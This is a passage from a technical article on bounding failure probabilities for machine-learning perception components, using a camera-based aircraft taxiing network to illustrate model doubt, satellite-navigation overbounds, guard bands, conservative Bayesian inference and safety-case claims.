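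*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that when the estimated probability of a global catastrophe is very small, the chance that the argument behind the estimate is flawed can matter more than the estimate itself. Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report's argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million. That is about 1,000 times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the case where the argument is flawed.

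Flaws at this rate are plausible. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. They also examine a safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a US particle accelerator, which put the risk of one kind of disaster below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. The analysis has about 30 steps, so a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake, over a million times the calculated risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a disaster probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for the Large Hadron Collider.

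This matters much less for moderate probabilities. The taxiing software in the second Asaadi study acts when the violation probability reaches 30%, and a 1% doubt can shift that probability by at most one percentage point.

### Is the limit too pessimistic?

One objection is that the inequality treats every false assumption as a certain violation, when a false assumption may do no harm. The collider analysis is an example. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than the analysis assumed, because nobody would be alive to observe Earth's destruction. Their corrected limit was 10⁻¹² per year, lower than the original.

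The objection is correct, but applying it requires a value for P(violation | not A). The table keeps the calculated 10⁻⁶ and the 1% doubt.

| Violation probability if an assumption is false | Overall violation probability |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% |
| 18%, as for the recalibrated network in fog | 0.18% |
| 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.01% | 0.0002% |

To stay within a factor of two of the calculated figure, the engineer has to show that the network would violate its bound on at most one image in 10,000 even if her model were wrong. This is hard because she has to account for faults she hasn't thought of.

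The objection is also weaker for a whole mission. Suppose a false assumption raises each image's chance of a violation to 1%, independently of the other images. About 87% of 200-image runs would then contain a violation. Including the cases where the assumption holds, the overall probability of a violation in a run would be about 0.9%, close to the inequality's limit of 1.02%.

Ord and colleagues argue that when a calculated probability is extremely low, nearly any alternative is higher. This is their reply to a related objection, that doubt about an argument could just as well lower the probability as raise it.

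A second argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions can reduce the doubt. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 0.01%. For the taxiing network, a Gaussian calculation and a count of violations in tests wouldn't be independent if both used images from clear weather, because fog would invalidate both.

Günther and Liggesmeyer (2023), in *Failure On Demand Analysis in the Case of Score Based Binary Classifiers*, bound a classifier's error probability while allowing for uncertainty in the parameters of its score distribution. The classifier chooses a class by the sign of the score. If the scores for one class are Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the probability of a wrong sign is Φ(−μ/σ). They calculate this at pessimistic confidence limits for μ and σ, then add the probability that one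 of the limits is wrong. In a simulation with 200 test cases, the plug-in estimate was 2.7% and the new bound was 7.3%. The bound still depends on the scores being Gaussian. When they applied the method to breast cancer data, the scores for malignant samples passed a normality test, but the scores for benign samples failed it.

### Wider distributions in satellite navigation

Satellite navigation deals with an approximate error distribution by replacing it with a wider one, called an overbound. A receiver calculates its position from its measured distances to several satellites. Nobody knows the exact distribution of the errors in these distances, and supporting systems have little capacity to transmit complicated descriptions of them. These systems therefore broadcast the parameters of a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian, that is deliberately too wide.

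DeCleene gave the first satisfactory definition in 2000, as Rife, Walter and Blanch (2004) explain in *Overbounding SBAS and GBAS Error Distributions with Excess-Mass Functions*. Let X be the actual error and O the overbound. For every distance t above zero,

P(O > t) ≥ P(X > t) and P(O < −t) ≥ P(X < −t)

so the overbound has at least as much probability beyond every distance on each side. Both distributions must also have a mean of zero, be symmetric and have a single peak.

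These conditions ensure that the overbound still works after the receiver adds independent errors. Suppose it adds X to another error Y. When X equals x, the sum stays within t if Y falls in a window of width 2t centred on −x. Because Y is symmetric with a single peak at zero, the window contains the most probability when x is zero, and less as x moves away in either direction. Replacing X with its overbound makes values far from zero more likely, so the sum becomes less likely to stay within t. The engineer can then replace Y with its own overbound by the same reasoning, because the overbound of X is also symmetric with a single peak. If Y had two peaks, a larger x could move the window onto one of them, and the argument would fail.

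An overbound can have more probability than the actual error beyond the limit that matters and still underestimate how often a sum of errors exceeds that limit. Suppose two independent errors are each spread evenly between −1.9 m and 1.9 m. Neither ever exceeds 2 m, so a Gaussian with a σ of 0.5 m has more probability beyond 2 m than the real distribution. But the sum of the two errors exceeds 2 m 22% of the time, while the sum of two such Gaussians does so only 0.5% of the time. Rife and colleagues explain that errors in the middle of the individual distributions contribute to the tails of the sum. To satisfy DeCleene's conditions, σ has to be at least 1.52 m, and at that value the Gaussian estimate is 35%, which is above the actual 22%.

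### How much wider?

In the earlier example, the network's errors have a standard deviation (σ) of 0.4 m on the 95% of images that are clear and 1.4 m on the 5% that are foggy. The overall σ is 0.5 m, but a Gaussian overbound needs a much larger σ.

| Smallest tail probability that the overbound must cover | Smallest σ |
|---|---|
| 0.77% (errors beyond 2 m) | 0.75 m |
| 0.1% | 0.99 m |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.11 m |
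| 10⁻⁷ | 1.25 m |
| Every tail probability, however small | 1.4 m |

In practice, engineers check the overbound only out to the required risk level, according to *Wide-Sense CDF Overbounding for GNSS Integrity* (Maliet, Mimouni et al., 2025). For a risk of 10⁻⁷, this would allow an overbound of 1.25 m instead of 1.4 m. But the 1.4 m overbound also stays valid for any mixture of clear and foggy images, because it covers each condition separately. A change in the weather could invalidate it only by bringing a condition with a larger spread.

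The wider Gaussian overstates how often moderate errors occur. With a σ of 1.25 m, it puts 11% of errors beyond 2 m, when the real share is 0.77%. *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-Tailed GNSS Measurement Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reduces this excess by using a Cauchy distribution near the centre and a Gaussian further out. A Cauchy distribution has a sharp peak and very heavy tails. For symmetric errors, this combination made the vertical protection level about 15% smaller on average than a single Gaussian did.

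Real errors are often biased as well. Rife and colleagues describe a remedy that uses two Gaussians, one shifted left by b and one shifted right by b. At every point, the probability of a smaller error must be at least as high under the left Gaussian as under the actual distribution, and at most as high under the right one. This paired bound requires independent errors but no symmetry and no single peak. If error i enters the position with weight sᵢ, the protection level is

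PL = K √(Σ sᵢ²σᵢ²) + Σ |sᵢ| bᵢ

where K depends on the permitted risk. For example, suppose a receiver averages four measurements, each with σ = 0.5 m and b = 0.3 m, and K is 5.33. Averaging halves the random part to 0.25 m, but the biases may all point the same way, so the full 0.3 m remains. The protection level is 1.33 + 0.3 = 1.63 m. If the system can't broadcast b separately, it can increase σ instead. To cover the same bias here, every σ would have to be 23% larger.

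Paired Gaussian bounds work poorly with heavy tails, because the right-hand Gaussian must also have less probability than the real errors on the far left. Maliet and colleagues tested them on five days of measurements from a station in France. The median GPS error was 0.23 standard units from zero, but the paired bound needed a shift of 4.9. Their method keeps the shift at 0.23 and doesn't require symmetry or a single peak, but it has to multiply the random part of the protection level by a factor that grows with the number of errors. When K is 5, this factor is 1.14 for ten errors and 1.84 for 100.

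An engineer who wants to use an overbound for a neural network also has to establish independence and determine how often the overbound fails. Successive camera images are not independent. Satellite errors are also correlated over time, and *Measurement Error Time-Correlation Modeling for Safety-Critical Navigation* develops methods for bounding their combined effect. The same paper notes that one navigation method uses overbounds as models of fault-free errors that are valid 99.999% of the time. By the model-doubt inequality, the remaining 0.001% is 100 times a risk target of 10⁻⁷, so receivers also need to check for faults, as the camera-based landing system does.

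### Guard bands

Some measurement standards require an item's measured value to lie inside the specification limit by a margin, which JCGM 106 calls a guard band, before the item can be accepted.

The taxiing software could apply a guard band to the 2 m limit on the aircraft's true offset from the centreline. Suppose the error in the estimated offset is Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviation σ = 0.6 m. With a guard band of g metres, the aircraft continues only if the estimated offset is within 2 − g metres of the centreline.

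| Guard band | Aircraft continues if the estimate is within | Probability of continuing when exactly on the centreline | Probability of continuing when exactly 2 m off it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 m | 99.9% | 50% |
| σ | 1.4 m | 98% | 16% |
| 2σ | 0.8 m | 82% | 2.3% |
| 3σ | 0.2 m | 26% | 0.13% |

A guard band also gives some protection if σ is wrong. If the true σ is 0.75 m and the engineer uses a guard band of 1.2 m, the probability rises from 2.3% to 5.5%, which is still far below 50%.

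With a larger σ, the guard band is wider and the software rejects more estimates. Once σ reaches 1 m, a 2σ guard band makes it reject every estimate, so the 1.25 m overbound above is unusable even though the network's errors are usually small. The engineer would do better to use a separate σ for each condition. In clear weather, a σ of 0.4 m gives a guard band of 0.8 m, and the aircraft can continue whenever the estimate is within 1.2 m. In fog, it would have to stop or use another instrument.

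### Taking the worst prior

Tests without violations reduce doubt about the assumptions, but mainly doubt about faults that affect many images. Suppose the engineer assigns a 1% probability to a fault that makes the network violate its bound on 5% of images. After 59 tests without a violation, this probability falls to 0.05%. If the fault causes violations on only 0.1% of images, the same tests lower its probability only from 1% to 0.94%.

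The result therefore depends on how she spreads her doubt over the possible violation rates, and she rarely has a good reason to prefer one spread to another. Peter Bishop, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference for this situation. The engineer states only the prior beliefs she can defend. She then uses the prior, among all those consistent with these beliefs, that gives the least favourable answer after the tests.

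In the first section's example, she gave a probability of 0.80 to the network violating its bound on at most one image in 1,000. Suppose she can defend this but can't say anything about the remaining 0.20. After 59 clean tests, she wants the probability that at least 99% of images meet the bound. The worst prior puts the 0.20 just above a violation rate of 1%, where the claim is false but clean tests are as likely as possible. It puts the 0.80 at exactly 0.1%, where clean tests are least likely among the rates that her belief covers. The probability of the claim is then

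0.80 × 0.999⁵⁹ / (0.80 × 0.999⁵⁹ + 0.20 × 0.99⁵⁹) = 87%

Her full prior gave 98.7% for the same claim. The figures differ because she left out violation rates between one in 1,000 and one in 20, without evidence for doing so.

The worst prior depends on the question. For the probability that the next image violates the bound, the worst prior puts the 0.20 at a rate of about 1.9%, which is high enough to raise that probability but low enough that the model would pass all 59 tests about a third of the time. The violation probability is then 0.24%, compared with 0.15% under her full prior. More clean tests can never bring the worst-case figure below 0.1%, because her stated belief doesn't rule out a rate of exactly 0.1%.

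If she can defend a probability θ that the network never violates the bound, the limit after n clean tests has a simple form:

P(next image violates the bound) ≤ (1 − θ)/(θ × e × n)

Here e is about 2.718. With θ = 0.9 and 1,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.004%, compared with 0.1% under a uniform prior. Such a belief may be reasonable for a simple, formally verified program. For the camera network, she gave this possibility a probability of only 0.10, and the exact worst-case calculation gives 0.11%, which is no better than the uniform prior.

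Nobody has to believe that the leftover probability really sits at a single unfavourable rate, because the result is a limit. A developer who finds the limit too cautious can tighten it by defending another belief. This caution applies only to the prior. The method still assumes that the test images are independent and come from the conditions of use.

### Writing the claim

The claim in a safety case has to say what the probability refers to. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe the common structure of claims, arguments and evidence, in which each argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, write the claim for a robot or vehicle as

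E[f(x)] < θ

where x is a scenario, f(x) is 1 if the scenario is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, and θ is now the largest acceptable risk. The average is over a distribution of scenarios, so the claim has no definite meaning until somebody specifies that distribution. He and colleagues warn that tests in a simulator use an estimate of it, which may understate the risk.

For the taxiing network, a complete claim might look like this:

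| Part | Content | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The error on one image exceeds 2 m | An analysis showing that smaller errors are safe for steering |
| Population | Daytime taxiing on one runway, in clear or overcast weather | Records of planned operations |
| Probability | At most 0.1%, at 95% confidence | 2,995 test images without a violation |
| First assumption | The test images represent operation | Random selection from operating records |
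| Second assumption | The test results are independent | One image from each taxi run |
| Third assumption | The recorded true positions are accurate | Calibration of the reference instrument |
| Monitor | Withdraws the claim in fog, after sunset, when σ is abnormally high or after any change to the network | Tests of the monitor in those conditions |

The 95% confidence accounts only for chance in the selection of test images. Doubt about the three assumptions adds to the uncertainty, and the engineer should state it separately.

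A monitor reduces this doubt because a false assumption is dangerous only while the aircraft still relies on the claim. For a violation that happens before the monitor withdraws the claim, the inequality becomes

P(violation while the claim is in force) ≤ P(violation | A) + P(not A and the monitor misses it)

If the assumptions fail 1% of the time and the monitor misses 10% of those failures, the second term falls from 1% to 0.1%. The engineer needs evidence for the 10% miss rate. Tests in fog measure how well the monitor detects fog, but they provide little evidence about failures on images that look familiar.

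The operator can also count violations in service. At a rate of 0.1%, she would expect ten violations in 10,000 independent images. If she withdraws the claim at 20 violations, she will wrongly withdraw it at most 0.35% of the time when the network meets the requirement, and will correctly withdraw it 98% of the time when the violation rate has tripled. Counting violations requires some runs with a reference instrument on board.

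Withdrawal after a change to the network is important because a system's owner may not control its updates. Lee and colleagues point out that a supplier can change a model without notice, so the version in use may no longer be the one the safety case describes.

### What standards specify

Aviation standards for satellite navigation specify much of the calculation. According to Maliet and colleagues, they set K to 5.33 for a risk of 10⁻⁷, the two-sided Gaussian value. The receiver can use this value safely because the σ it receives is meant to be an overbound. Using the same K with a σ straight from a neural network would be unjustified without first showing that this σ is also an overbound.

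Standards for whole systems usually set a target for the outcome, such as 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft (He et al.). If a camera network processed three images a second and any violation of the error bound could cause an accident, the union bound would limit the violation probability to about 10⁻¹³ per image. No feasible test could support a probability that low, so the safety case has to rely on other protections to keep a bad estimate from causing an accident.

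ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, accepts arguments based on a component's record in use. However, as Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) note in *CUBICS*, it doesn't prescribe how to build such arguments for machine-learning components, whose performance varies with the conditions and over time.

### Evidence for each situation

Herd and colleagues propose filling this gap by dividing operating conditions into situations, such as rain at night, and keeping a separate record of successes and failures for each. The component can run in "shadow mode", where engineers record its outputs but the vehicle doesn't act on them. If the system assigns a probability of 80% to one situation and 20% to another, a failure adds 0.8 to the first situation's failure count and 0.2 to the second's.

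The test used a network that detects people in driving images. The event counted is a missed person rather than an error above a bound, but the counting works the same way.

| Situation | People in the images | Estimated share detected |
|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 24,650 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 25% |

The overall detection rate of 65% has almost no statistical uncertainty, but it is a poor estimate of the rate in fog at dawn, where the network found only five of the 22 people. If its true detection rate there were 65%, it would do this badly about six times in 100,000, assuming independent detections. Detections of people in the same image are not independent, so the real evidence is weaker. Herd and colleagues treat the foggy situation mainly as one that needs more tests, but the evidence is already strong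 enough that a safety case could reasonably exclude fog at dawn and dusk until somebody improves the network.

With very few cases, the estimate comes mostly from the prior. The data contained only one truck on a foggy night. The network missed it, yet the method estimates a detection rate of 33%. Herd and colleagues present this estimate as very uncertain. Conservative Bayesian inference would go further and allow the claim to use only assumptions about trucks in fog that somebody can defend, and there may be none.

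Dividing the conditions more finely would leave many situations with hardly any data, since ten conditions with two values each already give 1,024 situations. The method also gives old results the same weight as new ones, so a long good record can hide a recent decline. Giving old results less weight would help, and the counts should restart whenever the network is updated. Neither change helps with a situation nobody has defined, which Herd and colleagues acknowledge falls outside their guarantee. The monitor therefore has to withdraw the claim whenever it can't match the current conditions to a situation with enough evidence.
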